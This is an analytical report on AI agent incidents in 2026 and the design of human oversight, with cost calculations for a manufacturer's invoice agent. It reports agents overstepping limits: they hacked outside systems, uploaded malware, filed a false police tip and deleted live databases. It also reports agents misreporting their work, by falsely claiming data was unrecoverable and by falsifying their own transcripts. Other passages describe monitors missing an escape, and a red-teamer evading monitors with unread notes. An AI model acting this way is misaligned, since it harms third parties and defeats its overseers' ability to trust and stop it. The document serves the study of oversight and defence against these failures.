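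One automatic defence did react at the time. Claude Mythos 5 had uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of software, and PyPI's security systems removed it after about an hour. By then, 15 systems had run it. In another incident, an unreleased model stopped by itself after identifying its target as real. When Anthropic later reran that model from points in the same transcript, it usually continued the attack, so the target may have been lucky.

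The July search also missed a batch of transcripts. Anthropic had relied on an AI agent to find the relevant ones, and discovered the omission in August while collecting records for an outside investigation by METR. The batch contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abort its task. Giving the model a way to stop and ask for help might have prevented the incident.

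Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is reassuring, but four cases are too few to measure what share of incidents a search misses. A search that missed half of all such incidents would still have about a 6% chance of finding all four (0.5⁴), if each were equally hard to find.

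Anthropic also tested whether its newer safeguards would have caught the three incidents it had studied closely. Its live monitors caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifiers from Claude Code's auto mode would have blocked two of the three. Its new offline monitors missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated. Like OpenAI's claim, these tests relied on hindsight, but they are more informative because Anthropic reports and explains a miss.

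Anthropic added monitoring and asked its testing partners to confirm before each evaluation that the sandbox has no unintended internet access and that the task can be solved. It also wants them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which remains clear even if someone has left a connection open. In that case, the statement "you do not have internet access" would be false, and the agent might conclude that the websites it sees are part of the exercise. Likewise, even if the manufacturer believes its agent has no permission to change bank details, it should tell the agent not to change them.

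### The false police tip

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia and had a form for sending tips to the police. The model submitted a message saying that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the page did not describe the killer. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that the model's instructions forbade it to log in, enter personal data or submit anything "destructive", but did not forbid submitting forms.

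Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the website marked the tip as spam and that police say nobody forwarded it to them. The spam filter, rather than Anthropic's own controls, therefore limited the harm.

According to news coverage, 72 days passed before Anthropic found the false homicide tip its model had sent. That matches the discovery date of 28 September given in Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026). Novaknown is a small news site, so this date is less certain than the day the police learned of the tip. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* reports that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it. If both dates are correct, Anthropic took 72 days to find the tip and another nine to tell the police, who called the delay "unacceptable".

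Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) includes the tip among several kinds of unintended behaviour. Claude also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. Some cases involved government websites, and Anthropic notified each agency. The company says the cases it has found had minimal real-world effects.

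Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has since turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations. This is a sensible fix, because the harm occurs when the model submits the form. For tasks that need the web, software could let an agent fill in a form but require a person to submit it. The manufacturer could also require a person to send any agent-drafted email that mentions bank details.

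### Incidents at ordinary companies

The cases at OpenAI and Anthropic mostly involved unusually capable models, many of which were doing hacking exercises without their normal safeguards. Ordinary companies face more familiar problems, though outsiders usually learn less about those problems.

In late October 2026, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. Futurism reported that Binance's investigation found months of preparation, including sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal told The Jerusalem Post that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only new element, since the other steps needed no AI. The long preparation gave Binance several chances to detect the hackers by conventional means. An intruder who gets into the manufacturer's systems some other way may also use its agent to carry out the rest of an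 attack. The manufacturer's logs should therefore record who gave the agent each instruction, and a new or unexpected source should trigger an alert.

Agents have also deleted data with no attacker involved. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an application with Replit's coding agent. Lemkin wrote on X that the agent deleted a live database holding records of more than 1,200 executives, despite instructions to make no further changes. It then wrongly told him that the data could not be restored. Lemkin noticed the loss while working with the agent and recovered the records himself. Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones, so that an agent could no longer damage live data during development.

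A similar case in April 2026 happened too fast for anyone to intervene. Jer Crane, founder of the car-rental software company PocketOS, wrote that a coding agent had deleted the company's live database and the attached backups in nine seconds. The agent had run into a credential problem and used a more powerful credential that it found in an unrelated file. An alert that reached a person within a minute would have come too late. A mandatory delay before deletion would have given staff time to cancel it, and a backup that the agent could not reach would have let them restore the data.

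In December 2025, a 13-hour outage at Amazon affected a tool customers use to track their cloud spending. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it had chosen to delete and recreate the environment. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer had broader permissions than expected, and began requiring peer review for access to live systems. A second person's approval would guard against an engineer's mistake as well as an agent's, so the dispute over blame hardly affects the choice of fix.

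People notice a missing database quickly because something stops working. After a fraudulent change of bank details, the payment still goes through and the ledger balances, so the manufacturer may not find out until the real supplier asks for its money a month later. In this respect, an invoice agent's failures are more like the ones Anthropic found in old transcripts, and the manufacturer cannot rely on employees to notice them.

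### Failures to detect and failures to escalate

A company fails to detect an incident when nobody there notices it. It fails to escalate the incident when someone notices but the information does not reach anyone who can and will act. In the 2026 cases, the delays differ greatly between the two kinds of failure.

| Case | From the event to the first notice | From the first notice to action |
|---|---|---|
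| Unauthorised internet access at OpenAI in May | Probably a few days at most | About eight weeks until OpenAI halted the tests, with a partial repair in July |
| Breach of Hugging Face, as seen by OpenAI | Eight days | Five and a half hours until the halt began |
| Anthropic's incident in April | About three months | Evaluations stopped the same day |
| Anthropic's incident in January | About seven months | The August search came after Anthropic had paused its evaluations |
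| False police tip | 72 days, if Novaknown's date is right | Nine days until Anthropic told the police |

Anthropic's cases were mainly failures to detect. It had the transcripts but had not searched them thoroughly, and it acted quickly once it did. OpenAI failed both to detect and to escalate. The failure to escalate was arguably worse because it wasted two warnings, and more computing power for monitoring would not have fixed it.

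Anthropic responded quickly to an incident caused by people, but only after an outsider reported it. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a few contractors used Anthropic's models outside their assigned work for several weeks, until the tip arrived in April 2026. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes.

The two kinds of failure need different fixes. The manufacturer can reduce failures to detect by checking every change to bank details and planting test cases in its logs. To reduce failures to escalate, it could keep one incident record for the finance and IT departments, and name a person who must read each entry and has the authority to stop the agent. It should also practise with planted alerts, so that it can discover a five-hour delay in reaching that person without losing £18,000.

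### Why published incidents are a biased sample

Published incidents are a poor guide to how often agents fail, because they leave out failures that nobody noticed. Anthropic found its first three cases because OpenAI had disclosed a similar one, and the fourth because it was preparing files for METR. A company that keeps no transcripts could not have found any of them.

Companies also choose much of what they publish. An invoice agent that pays the wrong supplier embarrasses the company and interests few newspapers, whereas a false murder tip makes headlines. Incidents that a control stopped in time rarely appear, so published cases make safeguards look less effective than they are. Stan (2026), in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police*, reports that the White House now requires disclosure. This may increase the number of known incidents even if agents behave no worse.

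Even a detailed report may be incomplete or change later. Anthropic withheld the names of the organisations in its October report, partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Members of the US Congress complained in a letter, published by the Office of Rep. Casar, that the company had not given them information they requested about the July cases. In July Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, but by September, after studying the transcripts in more depth, it had concluded that the models reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly.

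Any failure rate calculated from these reports depends almost entirely on the denominator. Six harmful runs among the 141,006 in Anthropic's first search is about one in 23,500. Seven among the 481 million transcripts in the wider search is about one in 69 million. Neither rate applies to invoices, since the harmful runs all came from hacking exercises. To estimate its own rate, the manufacturer would have to record how many invoices the agent processed, how many of those someone checked, and every error they found, including those a clerk corrected before 4 p.m.

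## Where people should intervene: calculations and studies of human reviewers

A person can intervene before an agent acts, during a run, after the run, or in an emergency. Every intervention trigger belongs to one of these points, which determines how much harm the person can still prevent.

| Point of intervention | Typical trigger | What a person can still prevent | At the manufacturer |
|---|---|---|---|
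| Approval before an action | A listed type of action | All of the harm | A change of bank details waits for a telephone call |
| Pause during a run | A suspicious pattern | The remaining steps | The agent stops after the bank rejects a payment three times |
| Review afterwards | A schedule or an alert | Repeats, and harm that someone can undo | A clerk reads the day's ledger corrections in the evening |
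| Emergency stop | Signs of serious harm in progress | Further harm by every affected agent | IT cuts off the agent's access and finance empties the 4 p.m. batch |

Requiring approval gives the most protection but also delays harmless work. A pause comes later, because a pattern becomes visible only after several steps. Review afterwards delays nothing and can improve the agent. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes real-time oversight, where someone corrects or halts a single output, from systemic oversight, where someone studies many cases over days or weeks and changes the system. For example, a clerk might correct one ledger entry, while a manager who reads a month of corrections may notice that the agent keeps confusing the same two suppliers.

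An emergency stop has to reach every agent involved. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), describes how a supervising agent can shut down while the agents it launched keep running unnoticed. It recommends a shutdown signal that passes down to those agents, a time limit after which each agent stops automatically, and a cap on how many can run at once.

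### When a hold is worth its cost

Whether to hold an action for approval is partly a question of money. Let *p* be the chance that the action is harmful, *L* the loss if a harmful action goes ahead, *r* the chance that a reviewer catches it, and *c* the cost of one review. Without a review, the expected loss is *pL*. With one, the company always pays *c* and still loses *L* when the reviewer misses the harm, so the expected cost is *c* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*. The review is cheaper if:

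*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*

Suppose a harmful action would cost a company $50,000, reviewers catch four out of five such actions, and each review costs $5. The company should hold an action for review if the probability that it is harmful, *p*, exceeds 5 ÷ (0.8 × 50,000) = 0.0125%, or one in 8,000.

The inputs below for the manufacturer are guesses, with staff time at £30 an hour and an average invoice of £3,000. The loss includes only what the company could not recover later, so a wrong ledger entry costs little.

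| Action | Cost of review | Chance of catching harm | Loss | Hold if the risk exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change a supplier's bank details | £5 | 0.8 | £18,000 | 1 in 2,880 |
| Send the whole day's batch | £10 | 0.5 | £600,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| Pay one long-standing account | £1 | 0.2 | £3,000 | 1 in 600 |
| Answer a supplier's email | £1 | 0.5 | £200 | 1 in 100 |
| Enter an invoice in the ledger | £1 | 0.5 | £20 | 1 in 10 |

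The agent changes bank details about 1,250 times a year. If one of those changes is fraudulent each year, the risk is 1 in 1,250, more than twice the threshold. The telephone calls would cost £6,250 a year and prevent an average loss of £14,400. If fraud happened only once in three years, the calls would cost somewhat more than they saved. But the manufacturer can't assume that fraud would stay that rare without the calls, because a thief who gets £18,000 from a company that makes no checks will probably come back.

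Checking individual payments to long-standing accounts is harder to justify. The agent makes about 50,000 payments a year, and more than 83 of them would have to be wrong before checking each one saved more than it cost. The catch rate in the table is low because a clerk who sees only a name and an amount would miss most of the errors. One 20-minute review of the whole batch is much better value, and is worth doing even if a disaster affecting every payment would happen only once in 120 years.

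The formula leaves out the reviewer's own mistakes. Gaube and colleagues point out that human oversight can itself introduce errors, and a clerk may reject a genuine change of account. If reviewers wrongly reject a share *f* of harmless actions, at a cost of *D* each time, the rule becomes:

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f* × *D*

If the clerk wrongly rejects 2% of genuine changes, and each rejection causes £50 of extra work and annoyance, this adds an average of £1 to the cost of a call. This added cost matters more for urgent work, where wrongly blocking an action can do serious damage.

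Expected loss is also a poor guide to whether a company could be ruined. A single £600,000 loss could close a company that would easily absorb 200 losses of £3,000 spread over several years. For harm on that scale, the company should rely on a limit that software enforces, whatever the formula gives.

### Rare harm and false alarms

Most companies cannot estimate the risk of each action separately, so they use a monitor to select actions for people to examine. Suppose a large company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which ten are harmful. The average risk is 0.01%, below the threshold of 0.0125%, so holding every action for review would cost more than it saved.

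Suppose an organisation's agents take 100,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. A monitor with 90% recall catches nine of the ten. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the 99,990 harmless actions, it raises about 1,000 false alarms. People then have about 1,009 alerts to review each day, more than 99% of them false. At two minutes each, the reviews take about 34 hours, the work of four or five full-time reviewers.

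A second filter reduces this workload at the cost of some missed harm. The second stage of Anthropic's classifier removed about 95% of the first stage's false alarms and kept about 89% of the real dangers that the first stage had caught. The same proportions would change the example like this:

| | Alerts a day | Real ones among them | Chance that an alert is real | Review time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
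| One filter | 1,009 | 9 | 0.9% | 34 hours |
| Two filters | 55 | 8 | 15% | Under 2 hours |

Taken literally, the threshold rule requires people to review all 954 alerts that the second filter discards. One of those alerts is a harmful action, so each carries a risk of about 0.1%, eight times the threshold. However, the threshold is based on reviewers still catching 80% of harmful actions after hours of false alarms. If reviewers catch a share *r* of the harmful actions they see, they catch 9 × *r* a day with one filter and 8 × *r* with two. They therefore catch more with the second filter if it raises *r* by more than an eighth, for example from 70% to 79%. The formula cannot show whether it does, because that depends on how reviewers cope with the load.

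The second filter also can't catch the harmful action that the first one missed. To catch it, the company would need another monitor that runs alongside the first and makes different mistakes. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 language models, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

The manufacturer has the same problem on a smaller scale. If its agent makes ten tool calls per invoice, a 1% false-alarm rate produces 20 alerts a day, or 40 minutes of work. That is 5,000 alerts a year, of which perhaps one is a real fraud. A second filter as good as Anthropic's would leave about one alert a day. The clerk would still see mostly false alarms, but would have time to investigate each one properly.

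### How well people catch dangerous actions

Anthropic ran an experiment on approval prompts with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research firm for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

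According to Anthropic, the testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. They stopped about 17% early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The auto mode classifier stopped 937 of the same commands, or 89%, and did equally well in long and short sessions.

The testers would also have added little to the classifier. They stopped six of the 116 commands that it allowed, or 5%, compared with 15% of those it blocked. If their mistakes had been independent of the classifier's, they would have stopped about 16 of the 116. The commands that the classifier missed were apparently harder for people to recognise too. Gaube and colleagues' most demanding standard for oversight is "synergy", where people and AI together do better than either alone. Together, the testers and the classifier would have stopped 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

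The experiment is good evidence that people who click through many prompts miss a lot, but the exact rate may not apply elsewhere. The testers worked in an artificial environment, and a developer might look harder at a command that could wipe out their own project, but people who know they are being evaluated are also often more careful. Some of the decline over a session could come from differences between testers, because those who reached 50 prompts may have clicked fastest. Anthropic also makes the product that did best in the comparison, and it does not report how often testers rejected safe commands.

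Automated reviewers can do badly too. Machine Heart describes a stress test with ambiguous requests in which Anthropic's classifier missed 70% of the risky actions that reached it and blocked 32% of the safe ones. People might also have struggled with these cases, since the instructions didn't make clear what the user wanted.

The threshold rule depends heavily on the catch rate. With a loss of $50,000 and a review cost of $5, a reviewer who catches 80% of harmful actions is worth having if the risk is at least one in 8,000. If the reviewer catches 13.6%, the risk has to be at least one in 1,360, and at 5%, at least one in 500. A company that assumes its reviewers are careful when they actually click through prompts will pay for many reviews that prevent very little harm.

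### Why reviewers miss things

Reid and colleagues describe several ways in which human scrutiny weakens. One is automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too much. Reviewers stop forming their own view of the task and so fail to notice when the output is wrong. Another is approval fatigue, which Reid and colleagues call decision fatigue. Reviewers may then disengage altogether, and over the years they may lose the skills they need to spot a mistake.

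These problems are older than AI agents. Gaube and colleagues draw on decades of research into automation in aviation, nuclear power and industry, and cite studies in which people failed to detect an AI system's wrong outputs or failed to intervene effectively. Their paper presents a framework and contains no new experiment. It usefully distinguishes between the understanding to recognise that something is wrong and the control to do something about it, both of which an overseer needs. Extra training won't help a clerk who recognises a suspicious payment but can't remove it from the batch.

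Fatigue and automation bias would both explain the decline in Anthropic's experiment, but they call for different remedies. Fewer requests will help a tired clerk, whereas a clerk who trusts the agent too much may approve a request with the agent's confident explanation just as quickly in the morning as in the afternoon. The manufacturer could reduce that risk by having the clerk look up the supplier's number and call for the account details before seeing what the agent has entered.

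### What users do when they can choose

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, from February 2026, examined how people use Claude Code in their own work. Blockchain News reports that new users let the agent run without any approvals in roughly 20% of sessions, while users who had completed 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

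Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* interprets the change as people moving from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks odd. That would be a sensible way to use limited attention. But a turn without approvals probably contains more actions, so interrupting 9% of turns could still mean fewer interruptions per action. People who stay for 750 sessions may also have been more confident from the start. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which reproduces Anthropic's text, also cautions that Claude Code asked for approval by default, so some users may simply have changed the settings to suit their preferences.

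The data also can't show whether people interrupt at the right moments. A programmer may stop an agent because it chose an ugly solution, then fail to stop it from deleting the wrong file. This kind of oversight works only if somebody is watching, but the manufacturer's agent works through 200 invoices while the clerks do other things, so it needs triggers that don't depend on a person noticing a problem.

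People seem to scrutinise plans more than single commands. Anthropic found that users approved 97% of permission prompts but rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented. A rejected plan isn't necessarily dangerous, since the user may just prefer another approach, but users evidently read the plans and have enough context to disagree. At 3:30 p.m., the manufacturer's agent could present the day's batch as one plan, showing how the total compares with a normal day's, the largest payments, and every account that has changed in the past month. A clerk would then make one decision instead of 200 and could understand what they were approving.

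### The case against approving everything

If a person spent two minutes on each of the 100,000 daily actions in the earlier example, the reviews would take about 3,300 hours a day, the work of about 440 full-time staff. The average review would prevent $4 of losses (0.0001 × 0.8 × 50,000) and cost $5. If reviewers caught only 13.6% of harmful actions instead of 80%, the average review would prevent 68 cents of losses.

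Requiring approval for every action also removes much of the reason for using an agent, because an agent can't work through the night if someone has to answer a prompt every few minutes. Users also find ways around the prompts, as some did with Codex. By June 2026, 49.5% of Claude Code's active command-line users had written a rule to let some commands run without asking, and many of these rules allowed practically anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Resilient Cyber's *The Human in the Loop Illusion* argues that these habits matter more than the headline approval rate. A company that requires approval for everything may therefore get less real review than one that requires it for only a few actions and makes it impossible to skip.

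### The case for keeping approval where harm is permanent

The speed of agents is also an argument for approval. When an action is fast and irreversible, like the nine-second deletion at PocketOS, a person can only help by deciding beforehand whether to allow it.

A reviewer's catch rate also depends on the task. Anthropic's testers glanced at a command and clicked, whereas the manufacturer's clerk telephones the supplier and asks for the account number, which gives the clerk evidence that neither the agent nor the monitor has. The 13.6% in the experiment is therefore a poor guide to how well the clerk's check would work, particularly if the clerk makes only five calls a day.

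People also know what they meant to allow, which Anthropic's classifier often misjudged. Asking them settles what they meant, as long as the question is specific, such as "Delete these 40 branches from the shared server?" rather than "Allow this command?" Anthropic wrote that switching to its classifier is "arguably a regression" for somebody who reviews every action carefully.

These arguments support requiring human approval for only a few actions, because each action added to the list takes reviewers' attention away from the others. Those actions should be chosen by the factors that set risk tiers, such as reversibility and size of loss.

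### Limits on reviewers' workload

Reid and colleagues propose a maximum review load for each reviewer, set by risk tier and time period. A company would track how long requests have been waiting, how many approvals each person gives per hour, how long they spend on each, and how often they escalate a request or overrule the agent. If the load exceeded the limit, the company would slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or bring in more reviewers.

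At the manufacturer, five calls of ten minutes and a 20-minute batch check take 70 minutes a day. The company might set the limit at two hours, enough for ten calls and the batch check. If 40 requests to change bank details arrived in one morning, the clerk would need nearly seven hours for the calls alone. Without a limit, the clerk would probably hurry through them before 4 p.m., which is what an attacker would want. Under the two-hour limit, the clerk would handle the ten most urgent requests and leave the other 30 until the next day, or until a colleague could help.

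Careful reviewers can have a very high approval rate. If only one request in 1,000 is harmful, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9%. The time per decision is more informative. For example, eight seconds is too short for a clerk to verify a change of bank details by phone.

Reid and colleagues also suggest keeping some decisions for people even if an agent could make them. Reviewers then stay involved and keep the skills they need to judge the agent's work. The manufacturer's clerks could process ten invoices a day from start to finish, which would also prepare them to take over during a long pause.

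### Planted errors

Planted cases can test reviewers as well as monitors. Reid and colleagues recommend inserting synthetic failures, known bad outputs or replays of near-misses into the approval queue and counting how many the reviewers catch. The right answer may be unclear for cases from past activity, so experts first establish it with enough time and resources. The company can then compare the experts' verdicts with the reviewers' decisions under a normal workload.

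Suppose the manufacturer plants two forged changes of bank details a month, and after a year the clerks have caught 20 out of 24, or 83%. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 63% to 95%. Even at 63%, the threshold for holding a change of bank details rises only from one in 2,880 to about one in 2,270, so the calls are still worth making. If the clerks had caught only three, the company would have learned, without losing any money, that its main safeguard barely works.

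Planted errors may also keep people alert, because a clerk who sees two forgeries a month has more reason to look for them than one who sees a real forgery every other year. As in Anthropic's experiment, software must ensure that approving a planted case has no real effect. The forgeries should vary, or the clerks will learn to recognise the tests. Some should arrive late in the afternoon, because a catch rate measured only at 9 a.m. would be too high. The company should also treat a miss as a fault in the process, at least at first. If clerks fear punishment for each miss, they may reject every unusual request and leave genuine suppliers unpaid.

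### Authority to stop and undo

Reviewers need the power to intervene in an agent's work as well as approve it. Reid and colleagues want them to be able to stop an agent, pause a workflow, withdraw access to a tool, roll back actions that have not yet taken effect, and switch the work to manual. Gaube and colleagues warn that giving overseers responsibility without this power creates only an illusion of control.

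Reid and colleagues describe an example from AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a digital workspace. In mid-2025 one agent invented a list of 93 contacts, and another created an empty file whose name suggested it held the list. Four agents then spent four days looking for the contacts. People repeatedly told them that the list did not exist, but the agents kept finding the file and treating it as proof that it did. Each agent wasted more than eight hours before a person ended the search. People therefore need to be able to stop an agent, not only correct it in conversation.

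At the manufacturer, any clerk who makes the phone calls should be able to remove a payment from the batch and suspend the agent's access to the payment scheduler without asking a manager. An unnecessary stop would delay payment of some invoices by a day. Restarting the agent can require a manager's approval, because restarting it wrongly could cost much more.

### When nobody answers

Every hold needs a default in case the reviewer is unavailable. Automatic approval after a delay would be a bad default for changes to bank details, because an attacker could send the request late on a Friday. Claude Code has a stricter default, which ends the process after repeated blocks when it is running without a user to ask.

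OpenAI's rule of August 2026 puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue an activity after an alert. The monitoring system pages the safety, security and research teams when it finds a likely violation of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that the rule covers training runs as well as evaluations, so a pause can interrupt very expensive work.

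During the Hugging Face incident on 19 July, the rule would have cut the delay before the halt from five and a half hours to 30 minutes. It is less clear whether the rule would have helped with the 27 June alert, which was true even though staff had an explanation for the agents' scanning. The rule works only if staff distinguish between knowing why something is happening and knowing that the alert is false.

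An escape in September showed that a quick response from staff is not enough. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*, reports that an agent in training used a gap in its sandbox's network filter to send questions to an outside chatbot. An alert went off about 12 minutes after the first successful question, and a staff member acknowledged it three minutes later. The training run should then have stopped automatically, but it didn't. Staff stopped it by hand about two and a half hours after the alert, two hours later than the 30-minute rule would allow if it applied to this alert.

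In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping its research jobs. According to OpenAI's *Control Room*, the system halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop or pause a job. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026), describes the mechanism. The monitor sends the job's identifier to Control Room, which marks the job as stopped. When the job next requests output from the model, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and refuses the request. Stopping a job can take up to 35 seconds because that software stores permissions briefly instead of checking them afresh at every request. OpenAI is working to shorten this delay.

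The 35 seconds start only when a person or software orders the halt. If staff take the full 30 minutes to decide, the faster switch hardly changes the total time. It helps most when software gives the order. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, a training job now stops automatically if monitoring detects that the model has reached the internet. Even with an automatic order, 35 seconds is nearly four times as long as the PocketOS agent needed to delete everything, so an emergency stop cannot replace approval for such actions.

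If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the jobs it controls get no more output until it is working again. An agent therefore cannot avoid a stop by disabling Control Room, but a fault in this one service can halt all frontier research. OpenAI can accept that for research, but a hospital or an airline would need a manual process ready before adopting the same default.

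For the manufacturer, the right default depends on the action and on the 4 p.m. deadline:

| Trigger | If nobody responds |
|---|---|
| A supplier's bank details change | The change and any payments to that supplier wait, with no time limit |
| Nobody has checked the day's batch by 3:50 p.m. | Small payments to long-standing accounts go out, and the rest wait until the next day |
| The bank rejects a payment three times | The agent leaves that invoice for a clerk and continues with the others |
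| The monitor reports a serious breach | Software suspends the agent's payment and email tools after 30 minutes, or at 3:55 p.m. if that comes first |
| The approval software fails | Changes of bank details stop, and clerks release urgent payments by hand |

OpenAI's 30 minutes would be too long for an alert at 3:40 p.m., because the money would leave before the time ran out. The software has to suspend the tools and also take any suspect payments out of the batch. Stopping an agent halfway through a task can also cause errors. For instance, the agent may have cancelled a duplicate payment but not yet scheduled the correct one, so the clerk who takes over needs a list of unfinished steps.

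## Outside assessments and surveys of organisations

Most published figures on agent monitoring come from the companies that run the agents. In 2026, researchers from METR and Redwood Research, two non-profits that study AI risk, gained enough access to AI developers to check some of those figures. Ordinary organisations have mostly described their own practices in surveys, which are much weaker evidence.

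### METR's Frontier Risk Report

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assesses the agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used internally over one month. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their unedited chains of thought, along with confidential information on how it used and monitored agents. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided what confidential information METR could publish.

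METR assessed whether the agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge or permission. It concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but not the means to make it highly robust. According to METR's *Progress Report March* (2026), the agents could not have hidden a large rogue deployment from an active investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

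When agents faced hard tasks, they routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the work or appear to have finished it. But METR knew of no case outside artificial scenarios in which an agent took extreme steps to gain long-term power. The companies' monitors had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, though the monitors varied in quality.

Outside testers at both Anthropic and OpenAI found gaps that agents could have used to avoid monitoring. At Anthropic, a METR researcher spent three weeks playing the part of a misaligned agent. The researcher planned the attacks in notes that no monitor read, and METR believes that monitors with access to them would have caught the attempt almost immediately. Current models have to do most of their difficult planning in their chain of thought, so the test probably makes evasion look easier than it would be for an agent.

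Means, motive and opportunity are also a useful way to think about the manufacturer's £18,000. The accounts-payable agent has the means to misdirect a payment because it can edit bank details. A Friday deadline might give it a motive to guess an account number, and it has an opportunity whenever nobody checks its edits.

METR openly describes the limits of its assessment. Until a company approved the use of its confidential information, it could withdraw without public notice, so readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started and dropped out. Companies could also redact or anonymise confidential details, and METR mentioned this only where it judged the omission highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. METR left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor central to the assessment, and it avoided inviting comparisons between companies. It says its need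 for good working relationships with the companies influenced these choices.

All of these limits would tend to make the companies look better, so they do little to weaken METR's warning that small rogue deployments were plausible. The reassuring part of METR's conclusion deserves more caution. It will also go out of date sooner, because METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months. METR tentatively planned another assessment for late 2026.

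### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

OpenAI let two METR employees and one from Redwood Research study how its agents had behaved in the July breach of Hugging Face. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes their six days at OpenAI's offices, over three visits. OpenAI had planned a single two-day visit but invited the investigators back twice after they raised questions about the data. They spoke with nine OpenAI researchers and received about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files that agents had posted on their message board.

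About 1,200 agents used the board, and roughly 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours, they had worked out how to generate the test's answers. But they wrongly believed that the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the answers. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, so locking away the answers alone would not have removed their reason to break in.

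The agents also looked for ways to falsify their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts contained at least one tool call that differed from what the agent had done. Wijk and colleagues found only small trials that were easy to spot, but could not rule out subtler falsifications. The manufacturer should therefore keep a second record that the agent cannot edit. The supplier register and payment scheduler can each log the changes they receive, and software can compare those logs with the agent's transcript every evening.

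To check how complete their data was, the investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had produced each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their transcripts accounted for well over 95% of the activity on the board. The manufacturer can measure its monitor's coverage in the same way, by picking 100 changes at random from the ledger and looking for each in the monitor's records. If all 100 are there, coverage is probably above 97%, because at 97% coverage the chance of finding all 100 would be about 5% (0.97¹⁰⁰).

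#### AI-written analysis of the logs

Reading all 1,300 transcripts would take one person about 35 working years, even if they averaged only a million tokens, so the three investigators gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI. Those agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators describe them as "often unreliable".

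One analysis agent missed a lot of data while preparing a chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. GPT-5.6 Sol also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. In one transcript, an agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious code change with a harmless-looking description, and the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators had a second analysis agent check the case, and it suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, since other agents on the message board had approved the change.

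The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol to examine the attack, and about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model, so it was examining its own misconduct. They saw no sign that it lied, but doubt they would have noticed. They checked what they could by hand and think a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors.

The same weakness can affect everyday monitoring, because a reviewer who sees only an AI model's summary of a flagged run may see the agent's justification without the evidence against it. At the manufacturer, the clerk should see the supplier's original email and the exact change to the register alongside any summary.

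#### The dispute over independence

Critics say an investigation on these terms cannot count as independent. OpenAI set the dates and the seven questions, could redact any non-public information, and limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning. The investigators could not run the research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI said it had also withdrawn that model from its own researchers. The investigators also admit they worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and say this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions.

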